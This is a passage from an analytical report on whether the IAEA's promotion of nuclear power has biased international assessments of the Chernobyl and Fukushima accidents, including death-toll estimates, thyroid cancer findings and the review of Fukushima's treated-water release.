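It also orders a worldwide mapping of the organisations working on radiation and health, their mandates and the gaps between them, "highlighting in particular WHO's mandate". The Director-General must report the results to the Assembly in 2028. The mapping can hardly be complete without the 1959 agreement, which divides the subject between the WHO and the IAEA. The Assembly wants the work done with other international organisations, so the IAEA will probably help to describe its own role. If governments decided after seeing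 the report to change the consultation clause, they would first have to ask the IAEA for a revision. If the IAEA refused, the WHO could give notice by 30 June 2029 and leave the agreement at the end of that year.

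## Assessing the health effects of Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. For the next twenty years the IAEA ran or hosted most of the large international assessments of the accident, although every severe finding hurt its promotion of nuclear power. Its advisers at first put too much blame on the operators. Experts it convened in 1990 missed the start of a sharp rise in childhood thyroid cancer. In 2005 it helped publicise a death toll that left out more than half of the deaths projected in the underlying research. Soviet secrecy explains most of the error about the operators, and weak data explain much of the error about thyroid cancer, but the way the agency presented the death toll is harder to excuse.

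### Operators or reactor

In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave the first detailed account of the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA's Director General, wrote up the meeting within a week, with help from several of the Soviet experts. In the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), INSAG attributed the explosion to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. The staff had been testing whether a slowing turbine could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. They had let the reactor's power fall far below the planned level, withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off safety systems.

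Control rods absorb neutrons, so lowering them into the core should slow the chain reaction. INSAG already knew that this type of reactor, the RBMK, was dangerous at low power because the reaction sped up as more of the cooling water turned to steam, which made still more steam. But nobody had told INSAG about a fault in the rods. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. In an emergency shutdown, the descending graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. On the night of the accident almost all of them were fully raised, and the attempted shutdown probably contributed to the reactor's destruction.

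Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest this in public, because some of them could not reproduce the power surge from the steam effect alone. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault at another Vienna conference in 1987. Two Soviet commissions, under N. A. Shteynberg and A. A. Abagyan, later supplied much more detail. INSAG revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which included both commissions' reports as annexes. Shteynberg's commission found that engineers had noticed the fault at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The reactor's chief designer had informed the other plants and promised to change the rods, but did not do so.

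INSAG also withdrew several accusations against the staff. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at low power. They had permission to disable the emergency cooling system, and normal procedures at low power required them to block one of the automatic shutdown signals. INSAG still thought they had acted very unwisely, above all by changing the test as they went along while the reactor was in an unplanned state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, complained in a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International that the revision still contained an error about the cooling water that he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

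This episode is weak evidence that promotion bent the agency's judgement. INSAG wrote in 1992 that its first account would have been different if the Soviet experts had described the rods in 1986, which is easy to believe. An agency that wanted to protect nuclear power also had a reason to blame the reactor, since only the Soviet Union used this design. Blaming the staff mainly suited the Soviet officials who had designed and approved the reactor. The agency's real weakness was that it depended on the Soviet government for the facts about that government's own reactor. INSAG members found the Soviet explanation plausible and later admitted that they had not tried to come up with alternatives, though they did warn in 1986 that it would be surprising if every detail turned out to be correct.

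### The International Chernobyl Project

By 1989 the Soviet government planned to let people stay in contaminated areas if their lifetime dose from the accident would be below 350 millisieverts (mSv). The sievert measures radiation dose by the harm it is likely to do, and most people receive a few millisieverts a year from natural sources. The Belarusian Academy of Sciences objected to the plan, and many residents no longer trusted the authorities. In October 1989 the Soviet government asked the IAEA to organise an international assessment of its policy.

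The result was the International Chernobyl Project, which ran from 1990 to 1991. The IAEA provided the secretariat, and the WHO, UNSCEAR, the European Commission and three other international bodies took part. An advisory committee of 21 scientists directed the work and was responsible for its findings. Its chairman, Itsuzo Shigematsu, headed the foundation in Hiroshima that studies survivors of the atomic bombs. About 200 experts worked without pay and made nearly 50 trips to the Soviet Union.

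The committee set out its findings in the IAEA's *The International Chernobyl Project* (1991). In the second half of 1990, medical teams examined 1,356 people in seven contaminated settlements and six comparison settlements with similar living conditions. They checked blood, thyroid glands, eyes, growth and blood pressure. The document also gives a figure of about 250 people per settlement, but that would total more than 3,000. The lower total fits much better with 20 people at each of five ages in each settlement. Other teams measured radiation doses, and the IAEA told its General Conference that these teams had monitored nearly 21,000 inhabitants.

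The Project covered only the roughly 825,000 people still living in the affected areas. It left out the "liquidators", the hundreds of thousands of workers who had cleaned up the site, and people who had moved away, except for some evacuees who had resettled in the areas under study. These groups included many of the people with the highest doses. The organisers openly acknowledged these omissions and said they could not have traced and examined everyone who had left. But whatever it found, a study with these omissions could show very little about the accident's total harm.

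The doctors found many sick adults, in about equal numbers in the contaminated and comparison settlements, but "no health disorders that could be attributed directly to radiation exposure". They also found severe anxiety. In the contaminated settlements 72 per cent of adults wanted to move away, against 8 per cent in the comparison settlements. The committee said these people were not irrational or "radiophobic", which critics of the Project often leave out. It also concluded that Soviet estimates of dose were two to three times too high and that the government had relocated more people than radiation protection required.

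This conclusion suited a government worried about the cost of moving people, and it did not harm an agency that promotes nuclear power. But the WHO had already sent its own experts in June 1989, and they too concluded that scientists who knew little about the effects of radiation were blaming it for health problems much more likely to come from stress. The WHO's team may have been wrong, or may have relied on the same small circle of specialists, but it reached the same view as the IAEA's experts without having a duty to promote nuclear power.

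### Thyroid cancer in Belarus

Radioactive iodine was one of the main substances the reactor released. Cows grazed on contaminated grass, children drank the milk, and the iodine collected in their thyroid glands, which are small and still growing. Children therefore received much larger thyroid doses than adults.

In September 1992 the journal Nature published a letter by Vasily Kazakov and two colleagues in Belarus. They reported that doctors there had diagnosed about four cases of thyroid cancer in children a year from 1986 to 1989, then 29 in 1990 and 55 in 1991. A second letter in the same issue came from a group that included Keith Baverstock of the WHO's European office, who had gone to Minsk to examine the evidence and found it convincing. Other scientists, including Shigematsu, wrote to the journal to urge caution, because doctors who look harder for small tumours find more of them.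 The number of cases kept rising, and few specialists now doubt that radiation caused many of them.

In its 1991 overview, the Project's committee wrote that children's thyroid doses were high enough that a detectable increase in thyroid tumours might appear later. It cited an official estimate of 30 to 40 gray, a very high dose, for the highest thyroid dose in the town of Bragin. But the committee was wrong to place the increase in the future, because it had already begun when the Project's doctors were in the field.

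Latency, the delay between exposure and illness, explains part of this mistake. Specialists relied heavily on studies of the bomb survivors and of patients who had received X-rays, in which thyroid cancer usually took longer than four years to appear, so most did not expect a wave of cases by 1990.

The examinations found nothing because the sample was too small. Belarus had more than two million children, so 29 cases in 1990 meant that roughly one child in 80,000 fell ill that year. The Project examined nearly 800 children, of whom perhaps 400 lived in contaminated settlements. Even if the risk there was ten times the national average, the doctors had only about a one-in-twenty chance of finding a new case. The organisers also chose the settlements mainly by how much caesium was in the soil, but iodine caused the thyroid cancers, and it did not always fall in the same places. The brochure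 version of the IAEA's *The International Chernobyl Project* explains that the teams could not measure the radioactive iodine themselves because it had decayed long before the Project began.

The examinations therefore could not have settled the question, and the Project should have relied on hospital records. Doctors in Minsk were treating most of the Belarusian children with thyroid cancer, and a visitor could have asked them how many they had operated on that year. The Project's experts did visit Minsk to review the official data. In the IAEA overview, the committee wrote that the data showed no marked increase in thyroid tumours, that an increase could not be excluded, and that "only hearsay information relating to such tumours was available".

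The historian Kate Brown challenges that sentence in *Manual for Survival* (2019), which draws on Soviet and international archives. By her account, doctors in Ukraine had given the Project's medical team tissue slides from about twenty children with thyroid cancer, and specialists in the United States had confirmed the diagnosis. If she is right, "hearsay" was the wrong word, and the committee's readers missed the most important medical fact about the accident for more than a year. Her account does not show why the committee wrote the sentence. A scientist who expected no cancers before about 1996 could honestly have attributed twenty cases to better detection. But an agency with nothing to promote would probably have found it easier to warn parents about the cases, and a warning in 1991 would have taken little effort.

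The delay mattered because doctors can treat thyroid cancer in children very successfully if they find it in time. A clearer statement in 1991 might have brought equipment, money and screening to Belarus sooner.

### How to project a death toll

Researchers have to estimate most of the deaths from Chernobyl, because a cancer caused by radiation looks the same as any other. They multiply the collective dose (the average dose times the number of people who received it) by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose.

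Take a million people who each receive 10 mSv, or 0.01 sievert. Their collective dose is 10,000 person-sieverts. The usual estimate for the risk is about 5 per cent per sievert, so the projection is

10,000 × 0.05 = 500 deaths.

About 200,000 of the million would die of cancer anyway. That number would vary by about 400 through chance alone, and a small difference in smoking rates would change it far more, so no study could reliably find the extra 500.

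The calculation assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold model. On this assumption, 500 people will also die if 100 million people each receive 0.1 mSv, a small fraction of the dose they get from natural sources every year. If radiation does no harm below some higher dose, none of them will die from it. Regulators use the model because it is simple and cautious. Using it to count deaths is more controversial because nobody can test it at such low doses.

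The first official figures show how much estimates of the death toll depend on their inputs. In the IAEA's 1986 report, INSAG gave a collective dose of two million person-sieverts for the European part of the Soviet Union, which at 5 per cent per sievert comes to 100,000 deaths. It also expected the accident to increase cancers in most of that region by no more than 0.15 per cent, and more likely by about 0.03 per cent. If 20 million out of 100 million people would die of cancer anyway, those increases would mean 30,000 and 6,000 more deaths. The toll looks far smaller as a percentage than as a number of deaths, so an agency that promotes nuclear power has an obvious reason to prefer percentages.

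According to the 2006 documentary film *The Battle of Chernobyl*, Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in 1986, arrived in Vienna with a projection of 40,000 deaths, and the meeting reduced it to 4,000. If this is true, officials bargained over a number they should have calculated. But the film relies on memories from twenty years later, and INSAG's published summary contains the large collective dose but neither death toll. Two million person-sieverts and a risk of 2 per cent per sievert would give exactly 40,000. The lower projection also had some basis in measurement. When the Project's teams later measured the caesium in people's bodies, they generally found less than Soviet and international models had predicted. They estimated the lifetime internal dose from caesium at 20 to 30 mSv, compared with the Soviet officials' estimate of 60 to 230 mSv.

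### From 4,000 deaths to 985,000

In 2003 the IAEA set up the Chernobyl Forum with seven other UN organisations, including the WHO, and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. In September 2005 the Forum announced that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from radiation. The estimate covered about 600,000 people with the highest doses: the liquidators of 1986 and 1987, the evacuees and the residents of the most contaminated areas. In its 2006 health report the WHO also projected about 5,000 deaths among some six million people in less contaminated parts of the three countries, for a total of up to 9,000.

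Elisabeth Cardis, an epidemiologist at the WHO's cancer research agency, and her colleagues estimated in 2006 that the accident would kill about 16,000 people across Europe by 2065, with an uncertainty interval from 6,700 to 38,000. The same year, *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (TORCH), by the British scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. A German Green member of the European Parliament had commissioned it as a reply to the Forum. *Chernobyl: Consequences of the Catastrophe for People and the Environment*, by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two Belarusian colleagues, was published in Russian in 2007 and attributes 985,000 deaths to the accident by 2004, far more than any of these estimates.

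| Estimate | People counted | Deaths | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, 2005 | About 600,000 with the highest doses | Up to 4,000 | Dose times risk |
| WHO, 2006 | The same, plus about 6 million in contaminated areas | Up to 9,000 | Dose times risk |
| Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | Most of Europe, until 2065 | 16,000 (6,700–38,000) | Dose times risk |
| TORCH, 2006 | The world | 30,000–60,000 | Dose times risk |
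| Yablokov and colleagues, 2007 | The world, until 2004 | 985,000 | Differences in recorded deaths |

The choice of population explains nearly all of the difference between the Forum and TORCH. The Forum counted 600,000 people, who received an average of roughly 60 mSv each, or 36,000 person-sieverts together. TORCH used a worldwide collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts, about 17 times as much, and risks of 5 and 10 per cent per sievert. The Forum's toll of 4,000 implies a higher risk, about 11 per cent per sievert, but it covers far fewer people.

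Limiting an estimate to a small population is defensible if readers know which population it covers. Doses among the 600,000 were high enough for the linear model to be reasonably credible, whereas most of the deaths TORCH estimates are among people whose total dose was less than they get from natural radiation in a year. The case against TORCH is that its estimate depends almost entirely on an assumption nobody can check, though much of radiation protection relies on the same assumption, including limits the IAEA itself recommends.

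The Forum's press release is harder to defend. The IAEA, the WHO and the UN Development Programme issued it under the title "Chernobyl: The True Scale of the Accident", and newspapers reported 4,000 as the total death toll. That figure left out a projected 5,000 further deaths in the rest of the affected population, although the projection was not new and came from the same line of research. Including them would have given 9,000, still a small number for the worst accident in the industry's history. The omission made the accident look less than half as deadly, which benefited the IAEA, the Forum's host. In April 2006 Nature reported that several scientists whose work the Forum had cited thought it had misrepresented them. The WHO's involvement did not prevent the omission, though its own report corrected it a few months later.

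Yablokov and his colleagues compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions without using doses, attributed the differences to radiation and extended the result to other countries. But death rates rose steeply across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, including in clean regions, for other reasons such as alcohol, poverty and the collapse of health care. Fairlie, who broadly praised the book, thought it did not look closely enough at this fall in life expectancy. The radiation scientist Monty Charles found tables and statements that seemed to contradict each other, and no discussion to support some of the projected cancer figures. Mikhail Balonov called the estimate closer to science fiction than science, but he had worked for the IAEA as the Forum's scientific secretary and was defending his own work. The New York Academy of Sciences published the English translation in 2009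 without peer review.

A simple calculation counts against Yablokov's toll of 985,000 deaths more strongly than any of the reviews. If a collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts caused those deaths, each person-sievert killed more than one person. In 1986 doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness in 203 plant workers and firefighters who had received between about 2 and 16 sieverts, and 29 of them died. At Yablokov's rate, none of them should have survived for long. His toll could be right only if the real collective dose was many times larger than anyone has measured, and the book contains no attempt to show this. Fairlie reasonably argues that researchers should not dismiss a study merely because it lacks dose estimates, since most people in the region never had their doses measured. Missing measurements are a reason to investigate a pattern of illness, but they cannot support a total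 of nearly a million deaths.

Campaigners sometimes compare this figure with a WHO toll of fewer than 50, as the group Independent WHO did in Boyer's article. The lower figure was a count of the deaths that the Forum could individually attribute to radiation by 2005, not a projection of the final toll. These deaths included 28 emergency workers who died of acute radiation sickness and 15 people who died of thyroid cancer.

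### The charges against the WHO

Independent WHO is also wrong to claim that the WHO waited five years before visiting the contaminated territories. The WHO sent a mission in June 1989, just over three years after the accident. That was still too long, but the WHO could not send doctors into the Soviet Union without an invitation, and the Soviet government kept its contamination maps secret until 1989. The Soviet government was therefore mostly to blame for the delay, although the WHO could have complained about it publicly.

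The charge about the 1995 conference is stronger. The WHO held a large meeting in Geneva that November on the health effects of Chernobyl and other radiation accidents, and never published full proceedings. In 2001 Hiroshi Nakajima, its Director-General at the time of the meeting, told a documentary maker that the WHO's legal ties with the IAEA were the reason. He added that the IAEA had more authority on nuclear matters because it reported to the Security Council.

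Nakajima's statement deserves more weight than anything else the critics have produced, because he was head of the WHO. It shows that he believed the IAEA could stop him, but not that it did. He produced no letter or instruction, and the 1959 agreement gives the IAEA no power to block a publication. The IAEA's right to report to the Security Council does not give it authority over other organisations either. Nakajima was also explaining a WHO failure for which he was responsible, so it was convenient for him to blame another organisation.

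The WHO's defenders reply that much of the material did appear. In 1996 the WHO published a long scientific report on its own Chernobyl projects, which had been a main subject of the Geneva meeting, and its statistical journal published some of the conference papers. Readers could find the main results, but not everything the several hundred participants had presented. In April 1996 the IAEA, the WHO and the European Commission held another conference in Vienna, which may be why campaigners disagree about whether the missing proceedings came from Geneva or Vienna. The IAEA published the Vienna proceedings in full, including the paper by Cardis and colleagues that projected about 9,000 deaths. It would be odd for the IAEA to publish this estimate, nine years before the Forum announced a lower number, if it wanted to suppress high ones.

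Baverstock was a WHO official when he helped to announce the thyroid cancers in a letter to Nature, so the agreement did not keep the WHO's staff from publishing a finding that embarrassed the IAEA's experts. By his own account, however, officials at the WHO's headquarters pressed him to withdraw the letter, whose finding turned out to be correct and urgent. If they did, they may have worried about offending the IAEA, the Soviet successor states or the scientists on the Project's committee. In 2006 Baverstock and the pathologist Dillwyn Williams criticised the whole international response as inadequate and called for a permanent research programme like the one for the bomb survivors, but governments have not paid for one.

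### What Kate Brown found

Brown's book makes the most serious recent case that officials understated the harm, because she used records that earlier critics had not seen. She found Soviet health reports showing that hospitals had admitted about 40,000 people in the months after the accident, many of them children. The published figure was about 300. In 1986 INSAG stated that none of the 135,000 evacuees had needed hospital treatment for radiation injuries. She also describes doctors in contaminated districts who reported rising rates of illness for years while officials in Moscow, and later foreign experts, explained the figures away.

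These records show that Soviet officials hid much from the public and from the IAEA. They are less useful for estimating how many people radiation harmed. Hospitals may have admitted many of the 40,000 for observation, or because frightened parents brought them in. Admission alone does not show what illness a patient had, and if 40,000 people had suffered acute radiation sickness, far more than a few dozen would have died. Brown also cites the 35,000 Ukrainian women who receive compensation because the state linked their husbands' deaths to Chernobyl. The compensation rules require only a possible connection with the accident, so the figure is not a count of radiation deaths, though it is no reason to assume there were none.

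The environmental scientist Jim Smith, who has studied Chernobyl for decades, attacked the book in the Journal of Radiological Protection. He argued that Brown had ignored most of the scientific literature on the accident and accepted claims of illness without asking what doses people had received. His criticism of her conclusions about health seems right, but it does not refute her evidence about what officials knew and when, which is what matters for the IAEA. A historian is better placed than a radiation biologist to show that somebody left a fact out of a report, and the thyroid slides are her best example.

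### Where the science stands

Thyroid cancer is still the only disease among the general public that scientists firmly attribute to the fallout. In 2018 UNSCEAR counted about 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people in Belarus, Ukraine and the most affected parts of Russia who were under 18 at the time of the accident. Nearly all these patients survive. UNSCEAR attributed about a quarter of the cases, or 5,000, to radiation, with a range from 7 to 50 per cent (1,400 to 10,000 cases). The range is wide because no test can tell a radiation-induced tumour from any other, and because doctors in these countries have searched for thyroid tumours with unusual care while the exposed children have reached ages at which such cancers are more common.

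The evidence on other diseases is weaker. The liquidators received an average external dose of 117 mSv. UNSCEAR has found signs of more leukaemia and cataracts among liquidators with higher doses, but no convincing increase in other cancers among the public. Fairlie and Sumner consider the link to cataracts and heart disease well established. A study that followed 4,810 Estonian liquidators for 26 years found no clear health effects from radiation, though it was too small to detect a modest increase in cancer. In 2021 researchers who sequenced the genomes of liquidators' children found no extra inherited mutations.

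In 1991 the IAEA Project's committee predicted that, apart from thyroid tumours, future cancers would be "difficult to discern, even with large and well designed" studies, and so far it has been right. But the lack of a visible increase does not show which projection is correct, because either 9,000 or 16,000 extra deaths would be impossible to find among the millions of people in Europe who die of cancer anyway.

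## Fukushima and the release of treated water

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The organisations that had assessed Chernobyl had to assess this accident under scrutiny from far more journalists and campaigners. The WHO led on health and published risk estimates that Japanese officials thought too high. The IAEA asked its members for a bigger role in reactor safety, and they refused. A decade later the IAEA reviewed Japan's plan to release treated water from the plant into the Pacific. Critics of the dual mandate have a better case about this review, though it concerns the question the IAEA agreed to answer more than the answer it gave.

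### The WHO's risk estimates

Under an emergency plan that international organisations had agreed before the accident, the WHO was responsible for assessing the risk to public health. It published preliminary estimates of radiation doses in May 2012. In February 2013 it published *Health risk assessment from the nuclear accident*, which estimated the resulting cancer risk. Independent experts chosen by the WHO carried out the 2013 assessment. UNSCEAR, the International Labour Organization and the Japanese government sent observers, who took part in the discussions but not the decisions. The report lists nobody from the IAEA among its contributors or observers.

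The experts worked out which radioactive substances had reached people and how, estimated the dose to each organ, and applied risk models based mainly on earlier exposures. They had data only up to September 2011. Where they had to guess, they chose assumptions to avoid underestimating the harm. They made separate calculations for people aged 1, 10 and 20 at the time of the accident.

In the two worst-hit places, the town of Namie and the village of Iitate, they put the average dose in the first year at 12 to 25 mSv. In the next group of places in Fukushima prefecture it was 3 to 5 mSv, and outside Japan it was well below 0.01 mSv. The risks were greatest for infants, and the WHO gave these upper estimates for the worst-hit place:

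| Cancer | Infants most at risk | Increase over normal lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | Girls | About 70% |
| Leukaemia | Boys | About 7% |
| Breast | Girls | About 6% |
| All solid cancers | Girls | About 4% |

The thyroid figure made headlines, but it is easy to misread because thyroid cancer is uncommon. About 0.75 per cent of Japanese women develop it in their lifetime, and the extra risk for baby girls in the worst-hit place was about 0.5 percentage points. Among 200 of these girls, one or two would normally have developed thyroid cancer, and the accident might have added one more case. The WHO expected no observable increase in cancer outside the most affected areas, even elsewhere in Fukushima prefecture.

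The WHO did not estimate a total number of cases, so there is no Fukushima equivalent of the disputed Chernobyl death tolls. It told World Nuclear News, for the article *WHO*, that it could not say how many people were in the most exposed groups because that would mean knowing where every resident of Namie and Iitate had lived. That is a good reason not to give a precise count, but the WHO could have given a rough range. Anyone who thinks the WHO avoids awkward totals can fairly cite this omission.

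### Japan's complaint

Japanese officials complained that the WHO's estimates were too high. An environment ministry official told the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that the WHO had assumed that people went on living in the evacuation zone and eating banned food. The mayor of Iitate also attacked the estimates. The critics were right that the WHO had been cautious, as it had said itself, but people did go on living for weeks in Iitate, one of the two worst-hit places. The village lay outside the 20-kilometre zone that the government first evacuated. On 30 March 2011 the IAEA announced that soil samples from Iitate exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation, and the government answered that residents did not need to leave immediately.

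The complaint is evidence against the claim that the WHO cannot speak about radiation. Japan had one of the world's largest reactor fleets and was a major contributor to the WHO, yet the WHO published a figure that Japan disliked. The IAEA, too, would presumably have preferred a lower figure. If the 1959 agreement gave it a veto, this was an obvious time to use it. The episode is weaker evidence about subtler pressure, because governments had already assigned the task to the WHO, so nobody had to risk proposing the study.

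(The IAEA's announcement about Iitate also fits badly with the idea that it protects nuclear power by playing down accidents. Its response in the first days was slow, and for information it again depended on the government whose reactors had failed, but it publicly contradicted that government within three weeks.)

Later assessments mostly came from UNSCEAR, which published a full report in 2014 and a review of new research in 2015. In 2021 it issued an update with better measurements and more realistic assumptions about evacuation and food. The update found no documented harm to the health of Fukushima residents that could be attributed directly to radiation. Its dose estimates were lower than the WHO's, which were early, cautious and based on six months of data. Neither body promotes nuclear power, so different mandates cannot explain the gap.

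UNSCEAR attributed the many thyroid cancers found in Fukushima's children since 2011 mainly to mass screening with sensitive ultrasound. In 1992, some scientists had wrongly suggested much the same explanation for thyroid cancers in Belarus. The explanation is more convincing for Fukushima, because thyroid doses there were far lower and doctors screened hundreds of thousands of children whether or not they had symptoms. But the earlier mistake is a good reason to keep examining Fukushima's children.

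### The safety action plan of 2011

In June 2011 the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, told a ministerial conference in Vienna that "business as usual" was not an option. He suggested that each country's regulator check all its nuclear plants and that the IAEA review randomly chosen plants as a second opinion, according to World Nuclear News' *Cooperation for the post-Fukushima era*. He thought the agency could review about one plant in ten, and it would ask for states' consent first (IAEA, 2011).

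Ministers asked him to prepare an action plan, and his staff circulated three drafts over a few weeks that summer. Journalists obtained them, so it is possible to follow the changes:

| Version | What it proposed for reviews of nuclear plants |
|---|---|
| First draft, August | IAEA checks on 10 per cent of the world's reactors over three years |
| Second draft, August | States would "commit to periodically invite" reviews, and each nuclear country would host at least one visit on how its plants operate within three years |
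| Third draft, 29 August | States "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" reviews, and the word "voluntarily" added to the three-year visit |
| Adopted plan, September | Voluntary reviews |

Dahl's *U.N. atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks* described the first draft, and Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compared the second and third. The third also dropped the claim that carrying out the plan would be a "significant step forward" for nuclear safety.

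The Board of Governors approved the plan by consensus on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it the following week. Accounts differ about who did most to weaken it. Reuters listed the United States, India, Pakistan and China among the countries that stressed national responsibility. A diplomat quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) named Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina as the main opponents. India, Pakistan and China appear on both lists. Other diplomats blamed American pressure above all, according to Energy Daily's *Post-Fukushima UN action plan approved*. These accounts all come from anonymous diplomats, some of whom had lost the argument.

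Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark wanted stricter measures, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*. The two groups did not split neatly by attitude to nuclear power. Germany had just decided to close its reactors, but France exported reactors and had the second-largest fleet in the world, and its president called at the United Nations for compulsory inspections. France's position is evidence against the idea that commercial interest in nuclear power made governments oppose outside reviews.

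The opponents' stated reason was that safety is each country's own responsibility. A government might also have feared that a critical review would embarrass its regulator or force it to close a plant. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, had been organising reviews of its members' plants since 1989 and kept the results confidential. Operators were willing to let outsiders in on those terms, which suggests that governments worried more about publicity and loss of control than about the visits themselves.

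A conflict of mandates explains little here, because a separate inspectorate would have needed consent from the same governments. The agency's promotional role may even have encouraged the secretariat's request, because Amano believed that the accident had damaged confidence in nuclear power, and credible inspections were one way to restore it. The critics' best argument is that the secretariat retreated quickly and then defended the result, with Amano promising a "steady improvement" in safety. A director with no industry to reassure might have told the public plainly that governments had refused. But the head of any international body who will soon need its members' votes has reasons to avoid criticizing them in public.

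### What is in the water

The melted fuel at Fukushima still needs cooling, and groundwater leaks into the damaged buildings. The cooling water and groundwater both pick up radioactive material. By 2023 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the plant, was storing more than 1.3 million cubic metres of this water in about 1,000 tanks and was running out of room.

TEPCO pumps the water through the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS), which uses absorbent materials to capture strontium, caesium, cobalt and dozens of other radioactive substances. TEPCO can treat a batch again if too much of these substances remains. ALPS cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because it is part of the water molecules. Small amounts of carbon-14 and other substances also remain.

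Tritium emits weak radiation that a sheet of paper can stop, so it is dangerous mainly when people swallow or inhale it. TEPCO mixes the treated water with seawater until it contains less than 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). This limit is about one-seventh of the WHO's guideline for drinking water. Before dilution, the water in the tanks had between about 100 and more than 1,000 times that limit. Dilution does not change the total amount of tritium. TEPCO releases the diluted water through an outlet a kilometre offshore and expects to continue for about 30 years.

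### What Japan asked the IAEA to review

The Japanese government decided in April 2021 to release the treated water into the sea, and then asked the IAEA to review whether its plan met international safety standards. Japan and the IAEA signed terms of reference in July. The agency's report on an early visit, *Review Mission to TEPCO and METI*, says the reviewers looked at sea discharge because Japan had requested this. They did not compare it with other ways of dealing with the water.

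A task force chaired by a senior IAEA official carried out the review. It included agency staff and outside experts from 11 countries, among them China, South Korea, Russia and the Marshall Islands. The outside experts served as individuals and advised the agency, which was responsible for the conclusions. By July 2023 the task force had made five review visits, and the agency had published six technical reports.

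On 4 July 2023 Grossi presented the IAEA's report to Japan's prime minister in Tokyo. The IAEA concluded in the executive summary that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". In the *Director General's Foreword*, Grossi called the release a national decision by Japan and wrote that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement". There is no mention in the summary or foreword of who paid for the review, which a reader judging its independence would want to know.

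The agency did not judge whether the release was justified. To be justified under the IAEA's own safety standards, an activity that creates radiation risks "must yield an overall benefit", and the agency's guidance includes economic, social and environmental effects in the calculation. At a meeting in June 2023, agency officials told Pacific representatives that "we are not reviewing any justification", according to *TEPCO's ALPS-treated Radioactive Water Dumping Plan Violates Essential Provisions* (Makhijani, 2023). The agency's reason was that Japan had already decided on the release before asking for the review.

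### The Pacific panel's objections

Arjun Makhijani, who heads an American research institute critical of the nuclear industry, was one of five scientists advising the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional organisation whose members are island states, Australia and New Zealand. He argues that people in Pacific countries will receive some dose of radiation, which carries some risk under the linear no-threshold model, and get no benefit from the release, so the harm to them must exceed the benefit.

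Japan replied that the guidance requires a benefit to society overall, not to each country. It also argued that the release should be judged as part of decommissioning the plant, which needs the space the tanks take up. In the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research's *Response of four Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel members* (2023), Makhijani and three colleagues answered that if the whole Pacific counts as one society, its other governments should share in the decision.

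Makhijani's version of the rule is too strict. Many nuclear plants release tritium into seas that other countries share, and on his reading none of them would be justified unless every neighbour benefited. But the four scientists' reply about who decides is hard to dismiss, because Japan was weighing its own benefit against harm to other people and no outside body checked its judgement.

The agency's case is much stronger on the size of the radiation harm. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, created after the accident to separate regulation from promotion, capped the public's dose from the release at 0.05 mSv a year. If a million people received the full amount for 30 years, the usual risk factor would give about 75 extra cancer deaths, compared with some 200,000 cancer deaths from other causes. TEPCO expects doses far below the cap, and hardly anyone eats enough fish from near the outlet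 to approach it.

At the June meeting an IAEA official called the doses "negligible, not low" and said that nobody could attribute any effect to them. Makhijani thought this contradicted the agency's own standards. The official was right only in the sense that no study could detect such an effect. The official also claimed that nature produces thousands of kilograms of tritium a year. Makhijani showed from UNSCEAR data that the true figure is between about 0.1 and 1.6 kilograms, so the official's figure was at least 1,000 times too high. The error did not affect the conclusion, because the official put the planned release at 10 grams over 30 years, or a third of a gram a year, which is at most about 0.3 per cent of natural production. But the error made the agency look like an advocate exaggerating to support its case.

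The panel also doubted the measurements. Its members complained that TEPCO had sampled too few tanks, had sampled them in a biased way, and had reported tellurium-127, which decays so fast that it should have disappeared years earlier. They wanted better tests of how tritium moves through marine food chains. These were reasonable concerns about a project that will last decades, but none is evidence that the doses will be high.

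The panel's alternative was to treat the water and use it to make concrete for places with little public contact, such as sea walls against tsunamis. Concrete a few thousandths of a millimetre thick stops tritium's radiation, and most of the tritium would decay within 60 years. Buesseler, Makhijani and colleagues suggested in *Summary of Information and Data Gathered at Meetings* (August 2022) that their options might have a far smaller impact than release. Japan said that it had already considered concrete, but the panel answered that Japan had considered a different and worse scheme. Japanese officials also pointed to the water's salt content and to evaporation during mixing, which would put some tritium into the air. Nobody seems to have compared concrete with release in detail, and a review limited to release into the sea could not do so.

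The panel's five members did not all take the same position. One of them, the Australian radiation scientist Antony Hooker, said publicly that the release was safe, according to Islands Business' *Japan's Fukushima wastewater plan is safe, says expert on Pacific islands panel*. He had co-written the paper proposing concrete, but he could consistently think that the release was safe and that a better plan existed. His name is not on the letter of July 2023.

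### China's objections

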